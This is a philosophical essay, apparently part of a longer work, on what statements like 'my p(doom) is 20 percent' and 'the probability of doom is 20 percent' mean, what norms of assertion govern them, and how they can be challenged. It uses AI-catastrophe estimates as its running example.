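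The rule causes trouble when people look back at old claims. Suppose the world reaches 2101 without an AI catastrophe. The people alive then will know that doom, as Ana and Ben defined it, didn't happen, so the rule will require them to count 20 percent and 2 percent as false and only 0 percent as true. Likewise, a weather forecaster who gave a 30 percent chance of rain will have said something false whether or not it rained. But people usually say that 30 percent was right, given what anyone could have known that morning. They seem to judge past forecasts by the evidence available at the time, which the rule doesn't allow. Buchanan and Dogramaci could reply that people are praising the forecaster's judgment, not the truth of the forecast, because their theory separates truth from rationality. But then truth is no longer what people care about when they ask whether Ana's number was right.

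Any version of the evidential reading also needs the evidence to support a definite figure, and the evidence about doom may not. Even Lennertz, who defends a theory of this kind, is only moderately optimistic that there are objective facts about evidential probability. If the evidence about AI supports only a range from 1 to 40 percent, "the probability of doom is 20 percent" is not strictly true on that evidence, though "it's somewhere between 1 and 40 percent" would be. Ana could say "roughly 20 percent" instead, but that would help only if the range were narrower.

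### Credences as beliefs about probability

On the same theory, Ana's credence of 20 percent is a belief that the probability of doom is 20 percent. Buchanan and Dogramaci give several arguments for this, one of which is about assertion. On the traditional view, belief comes in degrees, but assertion doesn't. Someone who says that rain is very likely hasn't asserted anything more strongly than someone who says that rain is unlikely, so the degree must be part of what they assert. A listener who trusts them can say "I believe what you told me", which makes sense only if people can believe the same thing that speakers assert. So the listener's belief also has a probability in its content.

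Their theory would also explain why people struggle to name their exact credences. If a novelist writes that a character is tall but never gives a height, readers have no exact height to discover. Similarly, if Ana believes only that doom is fairly unlikely but far from negligible, she has no exact credence to find. The theory also gives a simple reason why it is irrational to be more confident of rain than of rain or snow. Rain can't be more probable than rain or snow, so the two beliefs contradict each other.

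Ordinary English somewhat supports their view. It is much more natural to say "Willem thinks there's a 90% chance of rain" than "Willem is 90% confident that it will rain", which Buchanan and Dogramaci regard as invented language. On their theory, Patel's phrase about Christiano, that "Paul thinks" there is a 1 in 3 chance, is the normal way to attribute a credence to somebody, even though it seemed to mix two ways of stating a probability.

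If they are right, Ana's two sentences are related in the same way as "there are black swans" and "I believe that there are black swans". With her probability claim she asserts something, and with her credence report she says that she believes it. Whether she believes it is a fact about Ana and doesn't depend on Ben's evidence, so he can agree that she does and still think her belief is false. But Ana can't accept the report and reject the claim. "My p(doom) is 20 percent, but the probability of doom isn't 20 percent" becomes a version of "I believe that there are black swans, but there aren't any". The 5-or-35 case is no exception, because Ana rejects a claim about chance there. When she retreats to "my p(doom) is 20 percent", she asserts something different, but she still believes what she asserted before.

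### Evidence that nobody has worked through

One objection to this theory is that people can have a credence without believing that the evidence supports it. Lennertz calls this the Inscrutable Evidence Argument and illustrates it with a case adapted from the philosopher Jason Konek. Amy knows that the Post Office has delivered her package if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She knows that a prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but has no idea which, so she is 50 percent confident that the package has come.

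But Amy also knows how to multiply and subtract, so her evidence already settles what the digit is. A perfect reasoner with her evidence would be certain one way or the other. She therefore believes that the evidential probability of delivery is either 0 or 1, and does not believe that it is one half. If that is right, her credence of one half can't be a belief about evidential probability. (The package has come. The last digits of powers of 2 go 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeat. This exponent is one more than a multiple of 4, so the power ends in 2 and the prime ends in 1.)

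Amy is like Ana, who is unsure whether the chance is 5 or 35 percent, except that Amy is unsure what her *evidence* supports. Ana could be unsure of that too, because some arguments about AI concern what follows from facts that both sides accept. She might suspect that a perfect reasoner with her evidence would arrive at either 5 or 35 percent, and settle on 20 percent because she can't tell which.

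Buchanan and Dogramaci endorse a reply by Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson. Suppose a meteorologist has data that make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but knows that a drug has disrupted her ability to interpret them. She adopts a credence of one half that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci distinguish this credence from her belief about what the data support. They think the credence may be correct, because her total evidence includes both the data and her knowledge of the drug.

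This is convincing for the meteorologist, but Amy's case is harder. Adding "I haven't done the multiplication" to her evidence doesn't change what follows from it. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that evidential probability matches the credence of an ideally rational thinker, who presumably would have done the multiplication. To say that the evidential probability of delivery is one half, they would have to relax that ideal.

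Lennertz replies differently, by keeping the idea that credences are thoughts about evidential probability but not requiring these thoughts to be *beliefs*. People often *accept* something for a purpose without believing it. You might use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land even though you believe Einstein's theory instead. In another example, Zelda has complicated views about tipping and gets either $45 or $55 each time she calculates the tip on a restaurant bill. Her parking meter is running out, so she accepts $50 and tells everyone at the table to add $10, although she is sure that $50 is wrong. Amy can likewise accept that the probability of delivery is 50 percent when she decides whether to ask a neighbor to check her porch. Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is her credence or people only mistake it for one because she acts as if she had that credence.

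Both options cause problems. If acceptance can be a credence, Ana could truthfully report a p(doom) of 20 percent while believing the evidential probability is something else, so she could reject the impersonal claim after all. If acceptance can't be a credence, Amy doesn't have a credence of 50 percent, even though she bets and plans exactly like someone who does. Some people who state a p(doom) might then have no credence to report.

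If a neighbor asks Amy whether the package has come, she will say "it's fifty-fifty", and it would be pedantic to object that a perfect reasoner would be certain. So an ordinary probability claim doesn't seem to be about what a perfect reasoner would conclude. It may be about what a person of ordinary abilities could conclude from the evidence in the time available. Or Amy may just be expressing her credence, without describing what any evidence supports.

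### Expressing a credence without reporting it

In *Facts and the Function of Truth*, the philosopher Huw Price suggests that probability claims might not have a special subject matter, and might instead be a distinctive way of talking about other things. On this view, Ana is talking about doom itself, and her figure shows how confident she is that it will happen, so there is no separate fact about probability that would make her claim true.

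Price's *From Non-cognitivism to Global Expressivism* describes the earliest version of this view, in which "it is probable that" modifies the force of a claim and not its sense. Stephen Toulmin had similarly taken "probably" to mark a guarded assertion. This account works for "it will probably rain", which can be a cautious way of saying that it will rain, but not for "20 percent", because Ana isn't cautiously saying that AI will destroy us. If anything, she is saying that it won't. Later philosophers such as Seth Yalcin and Eric Swanson avoid this problem by linking probability claims to credences of particular sizes. Roughly, Ana expresses a credence of 20 percent, and Ben accepts what she says if he comes to share that credence.

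Moss agrees that Ana isn't asserting an ordinary proposition, but thinks that what she asserts does have a content. An ordinary proposition distinguishes ways the world might be, whereas Moss's contents distinguish ways of assigning probabilities. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical reading of Moss, gives the content of "the probability that P is .6" as {µ : µ(P) = .6}, the set of all probability assignments µ that give P a probability of 0.6. The content of Ana's claim is the set of assignments that give doom a probability of 0.2. A review of Moss's book *Probabilistic Knowledge* explains that these sets are a theorist's device that speakers and believers don't need to grasp.

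Ben can still call Ana's claim true on either approach. Price favors a "thin" notion of truth, on which a claim can be called true without a special kind of fact to back it up. Expressivists can therefore stop denying that probability claims are true or false, and keep their account of what people use such claims to do. According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, Moss too can say only that the belief that rain is likely is true if and only if rain is likely. They find this unsatisfying, and compare it to calling the number 5 true because somebody has used numbers to model beliefs. Their own theory gives a fuller account of what makes a probability claim true, but it awkwardly implies that the survivors in 2101 must call both Ana's and Ben's figures false.

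A well-known objection to expressivism in ethics also threatens the expressivist reading of probability claims. Ethical expressivists hold that "that is good" expresses approval without reporting it. Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, argue that this position is unstable. They start from John Locke's point that people can't agree to use a word as a sign for something they don't recognize. To use "good" as a sign of approval, speakers must therefore learn to say it when they *believe* that they approve. But under that convention, "that is good" is true when the speaker approves and false otherwise, so it reports their approval. By the same reasoning, people learn to say "the probability is 20 percent" when they believe that their credence is 20 percent, so the sentence reports that credence.

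Expressivists have looked for sentences that express a state of mind without reporting anything. "Snow is white" expresses a belief without reporting that the speaker has it, but Jackson and Pettit reply that it still reports that snow is white. "Boo" may report nothing, but they think this is only because the conventions for using it are loose, and the conventions for using "20 percent" are hardly loose. They even argue that "shut the door" is true, in the sense that matters here, if the speaker did give that command.

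Another objection, from Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar, is that people can agree *when* to use a word without agreeing that the word is *for* anything. Jackson and Pettit (2003) answer in *Locke, expressivism, conditionals* with the example of a police line-up. If you agree to nod when in front of the person you believe attacked you, you have also settled what the nod is for.

But you nod because of a belief about the attacker, not about your own state of mind. Children likewise learn to say "it's raining" when they believe it is, without first having to notice the belief. If Dogramaci is right about self-knowledge, people also find out how confident they are by thinking about the world. So Ana can reach a view about doom and express it by saying "the probability is 20 percent" before she forms any belief about her credence.

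Jackson and Pettit allow something similar for conditionals. They accept that speakers may have learned to say "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" when their credence in cancellation given rain is high. They don't think this alone gives the sentence truth conditions, because a conditional probability is not the probability of any proposition. Ana's credence in doom *is* the probability of a proposition, so their exception doesn't automatically cover it. But that proposition is that doom will happen, and it is plainly wrong to say that her claim is true if and only if doom happens. The convention for "20 percent" therefore doesn't supply truth conditions in any simple way either, and the Lockean argument seems weaker against expressivism about probability than against expressivism about ethics.

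Expressivists have more trouble explaining how Ben can believe what Ana told him, and what a probability claim contributes to a longer sentence. Ben can say "if the probability of doom is above 10 percent, the laboratories should stop" without expressing a credence above 10 percent, so the "if" clause must contribute something other than an expression of his confidence. It could contribute one of Moss's contents or a claim about evidential probability. These tests favor giving probability claims some content, but Amy's "it's fifty-fifty" counts against identifying that content with what a perfect reasoner would conclude.

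Even if the expressivists are right, Ana can't sensibly say "my p(doom) is 20 percent, but the probability of doom is 2 percent", because she would be reporting one credence and expressing another. Nor can she sensibly say it if "probability" means chance, since she couldn't rationally be certain that the chance was 2 percent and keep her credence at 20 percent. She can still deny that 20 percent is the chance of doom, or that a perfect reasoner would arrive at that figure.

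## What entitles a speaker to make each statement?

A speaker can be right by luck, so knowing what would make a sentence true does not settle who is entitled to say it. Carla is an engineer who maintains the servers at an AI company. She has never studied how AI might cause a catastrophe and has no model of the risk. During one gloomy week she became about 20 percent confident of doom, and her confidence has stayed there. Her credence is real, since she would spin the genie's wheel if 15 percent of it were marked "doom" but refuse if 25 percent were. Over dinner she says "my p(doom) is 20 percent", and a little later, "the probability of doom is 20 percent". Many people would not object to the credence report but would feel that she was not entitled to make the probability claim.

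Philosophers try to explain such reactions with a *norm of assertion*, a rule about what speakers must know, believe or have evidence for to assert something properly. The rule covers only what is wrong with an assertion as an assertion, not other reasons against making it. You shouldn't answer truthfully if a murderer asks where your children are, but as Whiting points out in *Stick to the Facts*, that doesn't show that true assertions break the rules of asserting.

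### Four proposed norms

The best-known proposal is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, on which a speaker may assert that p only if she knows that p. One argument for the norm is that it explains why a sentence like "Dogs bark, but I don't know that dogs bark" is absurd to assert, even though it could well be true of somebody. To assert the whole sentence properly, a speaker would have to know both halves. But if she knows that dogs bark, the second half is false, and nobody can know something false.

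Lotteries give another reason to think that a high probability doesn't entitle a speaker to a flat assertion. Elliot knows that the draw has taken place and that Stanley's ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but he hasn't seen the result. If he tells Stanley "your ticket didn't win", he is almost certainly right, but he still seems to have overstepped.

The strongest evidence against the knowledge norm is how often people break it without anyone objecting. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) describe Liam, who is 55 percent confident that John will bring Indian food to dinner. Asked what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", which is an ordinary answer. They also imagine a quiz contestant who admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War started but, when the host says to guess, answers, "The war started in 1760." Defenders of the knowledge norm can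 classify these remarks as predictions or guesses, which have laxer rules. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that this is cheating unless there is a way to tell assertions from guesses without relying on the norm, and they know of none.

Their own norm is to say what you *believe*, and they think belief requires very little confidence. Suppose Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. On their view, you can believe and say that Claire will win, even though your credence is only one quarter. "Somebody will win" would be safer but useless, and they think that both believing and asserting involve trading off accuracy against informativeness.

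Hedges create a problem for the view that flat assertion requires only belief. If somebody asks what a talk was about, "It was about population ethics, I believe" is a weaker answer than "It was about population ethics". Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle argue in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief* that if belief were enough, both answers would commit the speaker to the same thing, so the hedged one shouldn't be weaker. The difference can't just be that "I believe" implies the speaker doesn't know, because "or so I think, at least" leaves open whether the speaker knows and still weakens the answer. This is a good argument that flat assertions normally convey knowledge, but it doesn't explain why Liam's answer is fine, unless listeners relax the standard when they can tell that nobody has more than a guess.

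Whiting defends a third norm, on which you may assert that p if and only if p is *true*. This is close to a platitude. Someone who says in good faith that a shop is open, and then finds it shut, will admit to having been wrong. The obvious objection is that an assertion based on wishful thinking seems improper even if it turns out to be true. Whiting answers by distinguishing between whether there is a warrant for doing something and whether a person has that warrant. There is nothing wrong with eating edible mushrooms, but it is reckless if you can't tell them from poisonous ones. Similarly, a wishful thinker who happens to be right asserts something correct, but does so irresponsibly.

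The philosopher Jason Stanley proposed a more demanding norm, which Vollet (2020) develops in *Certainty and Assertion*. Under this norm, you may assert that p only if p is *epistemically certain* for you. This kind of certainty is a high degree of justification, not a feeling. In Vollet's example, a man's favorite guru's book has completely convinced him that he is a cabbage, but he still isn't entitled to say so. The best argument for the certainty norm is that "John will bring Indian, but I'm not completely confident that he will" also sounds bad. The knowledge norm doesn't explain this if people can know things without being certain of them.

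The philosopher Duncan Pritchard objects that the norm would forbid much of what people properly say. Vollet replies that the standard for "certain" shifts with context, as it does for "tall". A passenger phoning from a plane that has just landed can say it is certain that she is on the ground, while a student discussing Descartes's evil demon may deny that it is certain there is a table in the room. A shifting standard makes the norm easier to satisfy, but it also makes it harder to say in advance what the norm requires.

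### Reporting a credence that has no grounds

When Carla says "my p(doom) is 20 percent", she asserts that her credence in doom is about 20 percent. That is true, she believes it, and she knows it about as precisely as people ever know their own credences. It is also certain enough for a dinner conversation, as long as nobody takes "20" to rule out 19. She therefore satisfies all four norms even though she has no grounds for the 20 percent, because she is reporting her own credence and would need grounds only for a claim about doom itself.

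People can still criticize Carla for *having* the credence. Someone who says "I believe the earth is flat" can likewise be criticized for the belief, even if the report of it is impeccable. Van Fraassen held that people who state a credence have to stand behind it. The norms of assertion don't oblige Carla to do so. If she is obliged to, the most likely reason is that her credences ought to fit the evidence, whether or not she states them.

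### When the speaker is an expert

Suppose a television presenter introduces Carla as an AI expert and asks how worried people should be. She answers that her p(doom) is 20 percent. She has asserted only what she asserted at dinner, but viewers will infer more from it.

The philosopher Paul Grice called what speakers convey in this way, without asserting it, an *implicature*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks where John spends the summer and gets the answer "Somewhere in Canada." The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know where in Canada, because a cooperative speaker with better evidence would have been more specific. Carla's viewers can reason similarly. They want to know about AI, so a cooperative guest would mention her own credence only if she thought they could learn something about AI from it. They can do that only if she has grounds for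 her figure, so they conclude that she does. Carla has misled them, even though what she said is true.

She could have prevented this by adding that she had never looked into the question. Krakovna partly did so by saying "off the top of my head", as did Legg by saying he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. At a party where everyone is swapping figures, there may be nothing to prevent, because nobody expects the figures to be based on much evidence or expertise. Gold's complaint that anyone who states a probability implies expertise and evidence is therefore too broad, but it is about right for people who speak as experts and add no such caveat.

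An expert may also need to have examined the evidence herself. Lauffer (2024), in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, imagines a doctor who hasn't looked at a patient's charts but hears from her assistant that the patient has pancreatic cancer. She may know the diagnosis from what the assistant said, but she is in no position to announce it to the patient, who expects a doctor to have examined the evidence. An AI researcher who arrived at 20 percent mostly by deferring to colleagues has a legitimate credence to report, but viewers will probably take it for an independent impression. It would be better to mention the deference, as Hinton did when he gave his two figures.

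### Making a claim about doom

Whether Carla or Ana is entitled to say "the probability of doom is 20 percent" depends on what the sentence means. If "probability" means chance, the knowledge norm requires them to know the chance of doom, which nobody is in a position to know. Ana doesn't even believe that the chance is 20 percent, since she is sure that it is either 5 or 35 percent.

The belief norm can permit a speaker to state a chance of doom well below her credence in doom. Suppose Ana becomes 60 percent confident that the chance is 5 percent and 40 percent confident that it is 35 percent. Her credence in doom should be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 35 = 17 percent. But her best guess about the chance is 5 percent, so if a best guess is enough for assertion, she may say "the chance of doom is 5 percent". Anyone who used this figure to decide how much to spend on safety would be badly misled, because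 14 of the 17 points come from the possibility she left out. A norm that suits guesses about who will win a lottery may not suit statements about risk, where the less likely possibility can account for most of the danger.

If Ana's claim is about evidential probability, she doesn't have to know the chance of doom, only that the evidence supports doom to a degree of about 0.2. This is still demanding, because even if the evidence supports a definite figure, Ana must have weighed the evidence well enough to know what it is. A range or a lower limit is easier to know than a single number, so Hubinger needed less to be entitled to say ">10%" than to say "12%".

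Probability claims may instead just express credences. Then the most lenient requirement would be sincerity, which Carla meets. A more plausible requirement is that the credence be justified, meaning the speaker's evidence makes it reasonable. Carla's credence isn't justified, but Ana's might be, even if her evidence would equally have allowed 15 or 25 percent. Moss thinks even a justified credence is not enough.

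### Credences that amount to knowledge

Moss argues that credences, like full beliefs, can be knowledge, whereas philosophers traditionally say that an intermediate credence can only be justified or unjustified. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains that on Moss's view, believing that snow is likely is simply having a high credence in snow, not a further belief about chances, frequencies, evidence or anyone's state of mind. In her chapter *The case for probabilistic assertion*, Moss argues that people can assert exactly what they believe in this way, which would help to explain how they share probabilistic beliefs and act on them together. According to Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, Moss also adopts Williamson's knowledge norm for both belief and assertion. Under that norm, Ana may say that the probability of doom is 20 percent only if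 her credence of 20 percent is knowledge.

Carla's lucky guess isn't knowledge. A justified credence can also fall short of knowledge. Suppose the organizers of a rodeo know that 60 percent of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. The statistic justifies a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, a member of the audience, climbed it. Civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not, but it seems wrong to let the organizers sue him. According to Moss, this is because they don't *know* that Elwood is 60 percent likely to have climbed the fence, since they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistic.

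Ana could be in the organizers' position. If she settled on 20 percent because one in five past warnings about dangerous technologies had come true (an invented statistic), her credence might be justified. But she would have to rule out that AI is an exception, and much of the debate is about whether it is. She would have a better claim to knowledge if she had reasoned well from evidence about AI in particular and couldn't easily have reached a wrong figure. If reading different essays first would have left her at 5 or 50 percent, it is hard to say she knows that 20 is right.

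How much Ana has to rule out may depend on the conversation. Greco notes that Moss lets the meaning of "probably" shift with context, so in some contexts people can truly say they know that Elwood probably climbed the fence. To avoid unwelcome results, Moss adds that people are often morally required to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistic. Greco doubts that this settles hard cases or helps with nonmoral ones. The requirement doesn't settle whether Ana has to consider how AI might differ from earlier technologies.

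Moss's view awkwardly requires Ben to deny that Ana knows doom is 20 percent likely, however carefully she has worked. Nobody can know something false, and Ben can't accept her figure while his own credence is 2 percent. Ana likewise has to deny that he knows his figure. Under the knowledge norm, at most one of them is entitled to make their claim, and possibly neither is, but both are still entitled to report their credences.

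Ben might want to say that Ana is wrong but justified. MacFarlane thinks even this is difficult to say on Moss's view, because a justified belief is one formed in a way that tends to lead to the truth, and from Ben's perspective Ana's way of forming beliefs doesn't.

MacFarlane raises a related problem about a fair coin that you have tossed but not looked at. You seem to know that it is 50 percent likely to have landed heads. You also expect that once you look, you will know either that it certainly landed heads or that it certainly didn't. But if you now know that heads is 50 percent likely, you have to expect that looking will give you a false belief, which is absurd. MacFarlane avoids this by making truth depend on the information of the person assessing the claim, an option Moss rejects. The example suggests that "knowledge" is hard to apply to probabilities when people have different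 evidence, as Ana and Ben do, but it doesn't refute Moss's idea that some credences are better than merely justified ones.

### Carla's two sentences

The table gives a verdict on each of Carla's remarks at dinner.

| Norm | "My p(doom) is 20 percent" | "The probability of doom is 20 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Williamson) | Proper | Improper, whether the claim is about chance, about evidence or, as Moss holds, expresses a credence |
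| Truth (Whiting) | Proper | Proper only if she happens to be right |
| Certainty (Stanley, Vollet) | Proper at dinner, if "20" means "about 20" | Improper |
| Belief (Mandelkern and Dorst) | Proper | Proper if any sincere belief will do, improper if the belief must be rational |

The two lenient verdicts on Carla's probability claim still leave room to criticize her. Even if 20 percent happened to be right, Whiting could call her irresponsible for saying so. Mandelkern and Dorst assume that the people in their examples match their beliefs to their evidence, as Liam does when he relies on his friend's taste in food. Carla has done nothing like that, so their verdict may not apply to her.

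Under the knowledge norm, even a researcher who has thought about AI risk for ten years shouldn't say flatly that the probability of doom is 20 percent, because she probably doesn't know that it is 20 rather than 15. Such researchers often say "I think" or "roughly", as one would expect if they felt that they would be claiming too much by stating a flat figure. This counts against rejecting the norm as too strict.

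### What a hedge withdraws

Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, hold that speakers who assert something flatly represent themselves as knowing it, and that a hedge withdraws this claim to knowledge. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" is fine, but "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" is odd, since someone who knows has no reason to hedge. They suggest that speakers take on less responsibility for a claim when they represent themselves as in a weaker position to make it.

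Whether a word hedges depends on the question. If somebody asks who left the party, "Jane probably left" is a hedged answer about Jane. If they ask who *probably* left, the same words are an unhedged answer about a probability. So when Ben asks Ana how probable doom is and she replies "20 percent", her answer is unhedged. Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* gives a parallel case about a houseplant left without water. If someone asks whether it might have wilted, "It might have" is an unhedged answer, while "I think it might have" is hedged.

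Philosophers disagree about which norm applies to hedged statements. Benton and van Elswyk consider the possibility that hedged statements are acts such as guessing and conjecturing rather than assertions, and that each act has its own standard, lower than the one for assertion. That would explain why someone who says "Jane, I guess, left the party" does nothing wrong by merely guessing. But there might then have to be as many kinds of act as there are degrees of uncertainty. Rachel McKinnon proposes a single flexible norm that requires only supportive reasons, but then it is unclear what anyone would gain by hedging.

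Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* also proposes one norm for flat and hedged statements, roughly that speakers must be in the position they signal. A flat statement signals knowledge, and "I think" signals something less. This seems the most economical account because it explains why speakers who hedge don't need to know what they say is true but must still meet some standard.

A speaker who hedges might instead be making an ordinary assertion of something weaker. On this view, someone who says "I think it's 20 percent" asserts only that they think so. This fits only answers to questions about the speaker's own opinions, such as "what's your p(doom)?"

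Ana can therefore retreat from her flat claim in two ways. If she says "I think the probability of doom is 20 percent", she is still making the claim and has to defend the number, but to a lower standard. If she says "my p(doom) is 20 percent" purely as a report, the standard is the same as for the flat claim, but she is now describing her own credence, which she can easily know.

How far the hedge lowers the standard depends on what thinking or believing something requires. Some philosophers hold that knowledge is the norm of belief as well as of assertion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* counts this among the most prominent proposals in the area. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle reject it because "I believe" would then commit a speaker to knowledge and couldn't work as a hedge. Lauffer replies that flat assertion often requires a specific kind of knowledge, such as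 the doctor's knowledge of the charts, and that "I believe" disclaims only that kind. If Lauffer is right, Ana shouldn't believe that the probability is 20 percent unless she knows it, even if she hedges when she says so.

Hedging more than necessary also has a drawback. Van Elswyk thinks hedges exist to alert listeners to the risk of relying on what they hear, and that a hedged statement entitles listeners only to a weaker attitude than a flat one would. A researcher who has excellent evidence for 20 percent but says "I think" to avoid criticism gives the public less warrant for relying on the figure. Reporting it as "my p(doom)" could give them even less.

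Carla gains little by saying "I think the probability of doom is 20 percent", because even believing that requires some grounds and she has none. She could say "at a wild guess, 20 percent", since a guess requires almost no grounds, and her listeners would know to give it little weight.

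## How can each statement be challenged?

Ana tells Ben that the probability of doom is 20 percent. "No, it's far lower," he says. "Why 20?" She answers that nobody can check what a very capable AI system is really aiming at, and that companies are building such systems anyway. Ben replies that people trained dogs for thousands of years without knowing what went on in the dogs' heads. Ana can't think of a good answer. "It's only my p(doom)," she says. "But do you really think that?" asks Ben. "You're paying into a pension you can't touch until 2060. And last week you told me you were 90 percent sure we'd get to 2100 without an AI catastrophe."

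Ben has challenged Ana in five ways, and they don't all work equally well against both of her sentences.

| Challenge | Against "my p(doom) is 20 percent" | Against "the probability of doom is 20 percent" | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity: "Do you really think that?" | If Ben is right, the report is false | Ana has misled him, but the figure may still be correct | Signs that she gives the same figure in private, or when it costs her something |
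| Self-knowledge: "You don't act like it" | If Ben is right, the report is false, though honest | Leaves the figure untouched | Showing that her choices make sense at 20 percent |
| Coherence: "You said 90 percent for no catastrophe" | Both reports may be true, but one of the credences has to change | The two claims can't both be true | Showing that the figures are for different outcomes, or revising one |
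| Grounds: "Why 20?", "How do you know?" | Asks what justifies her credence, or only how she came to have it | Asks for evidence about doom | Evidence and arguments about AI |
| Truth: "No, it's far lower" | Doesn't contradict the report | Contradicts the claim | Reasons for thinking 20 percent is closer than Ben's figure |

Ana's pension is a poor argument against her figure. Someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent still has, as far as AI is concerned, an 80 percent chance of needing the money. The pension would be harder to explain if she had said 95 percent. People would act much the same from day to day with a p(doom) of 20 percent as with one of 2 percent, so "you don't act like it" is seldom a strong objection to a figure as low as hers.

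Ben's challenge is stronger when he raises the 90 percent. Ana's two figures add up to 110 percent, but the probabilities that a catastrophe will and won't happen by 2100 must add up to 100 percent. If she meant both as probability claims, she has contradicted herself. If she was reporting her credences, both reports could be accurate, since people often have inconsistent credences. Ben has shown that her opinions are inconsistent, but not which one she should give up.

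If Ana reports a 20 percent credence in doom and Ben asks "Why 20?", he could be asking what caused her credence or what supports it. She could truthfully answer that she read a frightening book when she was fifteen, which would explain her credence without supporting it. That wouldn't answer Ben's question if she had instead claimed that doom is 20 percent probable. Pinto (2007), in *On Understanding 'Probably' and Other Modal Qualifiers*, argues that "it is probable that p" amounts to "it is reasonable to expect that p". If so, anyone who calls something probable has claimed that there are good reasons to expect it, and a listener can fairly ask what they are.

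Ana doesn't expect doom, so this definition doesn't cover her figure directly. But Pinto also thinks numerical probabilities are appropriate only where there is evidence to base them on. Elsewhere, people have to rely on what they expect and what they regard as a genuine possibility. A possibility can matter without a number. Pinto's example is that the mere possibility of another accident like Chernobyl is a reason to think especially carefully about whether to tolerate nuclear plants. So if asked "why 20?", Ana could admit that she can't defend 20 in particular. She could instead defend the weaker claim that doom is possible enough to worry about, which Ben might also accept, even though his figure is 2 percent.

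Listeners may not know which kind of statement they are challenging. Pinto quotes the philosopher Jonathan Adler, who observed that people easily confuse partial beliefs with judgments about objective probability because speakers tend not to mention themselves. For example, "It's probable that Mary will meet us" usually means that it is probable given what the speaker believes.

### Toulmin on "probably"

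The best-known attempt to explain "probably" by what speakers do with it is in Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (2003, first published in 1958). On his account, someone who says "it will probably rain this evening" is talking about the rain, just as she would be if she left out "probably". The word shows only that she is committing herself "guardedly (tentatively, with reservations)". She should have evidence before she says it, but her sentence isn't about that evidence or her confidence.

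Toulmin distinguishes improper claims from mistaken ones. Suppose a forecaster with good data says that it will probably rain, and the evening stays dry. She was mistaken and can't go on saying it, and people may reasonably ask what made her think so, but her claim was proper when she made it. Somebody who said the same thing because of a dream would have made an improper claim even if it had poured. If Carla, the engineer with no grounds for her opinion, says that AI will probably destroy us, Ben can object immediately, without waiting until 2100 to find out whether she was also mistaken.

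Toulmin also separates the *force* of "probably", which is always to guard a commitment, from the *criteria* for using it, which vary with the subject. *Beyond Toulmin vs. Carnap on 'Probability'* still finds this distinction illuminating, though it also argues that the debate over what probability is concerns something real. The distinction helps explain why "how do you know?" is so hard to answer about doom. Weather forecasters broadly agree on what data someone needs before saying that it will probably rain. People who argue about AI have no such agreement, so Ana may offer an argument that she considers ample evidence and Ben considers no evidence at all.

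The account fits "probably" better than it fits a figure like Ana's, since "20 percent" is not a guarded way of saying that doom will happen. If it were a guarded way of saying that doom won't happen, she and Ben would have little to argue about. In *Probably*, a defence of Toulmin, Ennis (2005) gives an example of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. "Probably I will not roll a one" is inconsistent with "I believe I will roll a one". "The probability of rolling a one is one sixth" is not inconsistent with that statement in the same way, although a person who asserted both might be irrational.

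### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle accused Toulmin of confusing what "probably" means with what people use it to do. Searle argued that a word must be able to mean the same thing in every grammatical kind of sentence. "Promise" meets this condition, because "if he promises to wash the dishes" refers to the act he would perform by saying "I promise". But "good" can't mean "I commend this", because "this used to be good" doesn't mean "I used to commend this". Searle thought Toulmin's account of "probably" failed in the same way, since "It was probably raining when the ship sank" doesn't report that anyone made a guarded assertion at the time.

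The philosopher David Botting (2018) examines Ennis's reply, in a later essay, that a speaker who uses "probably" about the past is making a guarded commitment *now* about how things were then. That seems a fair description of the sentence about the ship, but it doesn't save the analogy with promising, because "he promised" does report a past promise. Ennis also considered the conditional that if a raccoon probably won't bother a woman, it is probably safe for her to turn away from it. He took the conditional to mean that if the first guarded commitment is justified, so is the second. Botting finds this reading strained. It is more natural to take the speaker as supposing that the raccoon is highly likely to leave her alone.

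Botting agrees with Searle about what "probably" means, but keeps Toulmin's account as a description of the word's *pragmatics*, which is what speakers do with a sentence beyond its literal meaning. In Botting's view, "it will probably rain" always states a probability, and speakers often state it to make a guarded prediction. The probability is relative to *all* the evidence, so speakers who have only some of it are estimating the probability.

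This explains why there are two ways to disagree with "it will probably rain this evening". You can reject the guarded prediction by saying "no, it won't", or the statement about probability by saying "no, that's unlikely". If you say "I probably won't come to the party", a friend who knows you well will reply "yes, you will", and she would sound very strange if she told you that the probability of your absence was low. The appropriate reply depends on what the speaker was using the sentence to do.

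"No, it's far lower" contradicts a figure like Ana's, but "No, we'll be fine" doesn't, because she thinks so too, with 80 percent confidence. People often give the second reply to those who warn of a catastrophe, but it doesn't rebut the warning.

The same distinction affects whether later events can refute a statement. Suppose a photograph shows that you rolled boxcars (double six). Ennis noted that it would be inconsistent to say "I probably did not roll boxcars, but I rolled boxcars". But you can consistently say that the probability was 1 in 36 and it happened anyway. If the world reaches 2101 intact, people could say that the probability of doom had been 20 percent and they had been lucky. Survival would therefore not refute Ana's figure in the way it would refute "AI will probably destroy us".

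### The retreat to "only my p(doom)"

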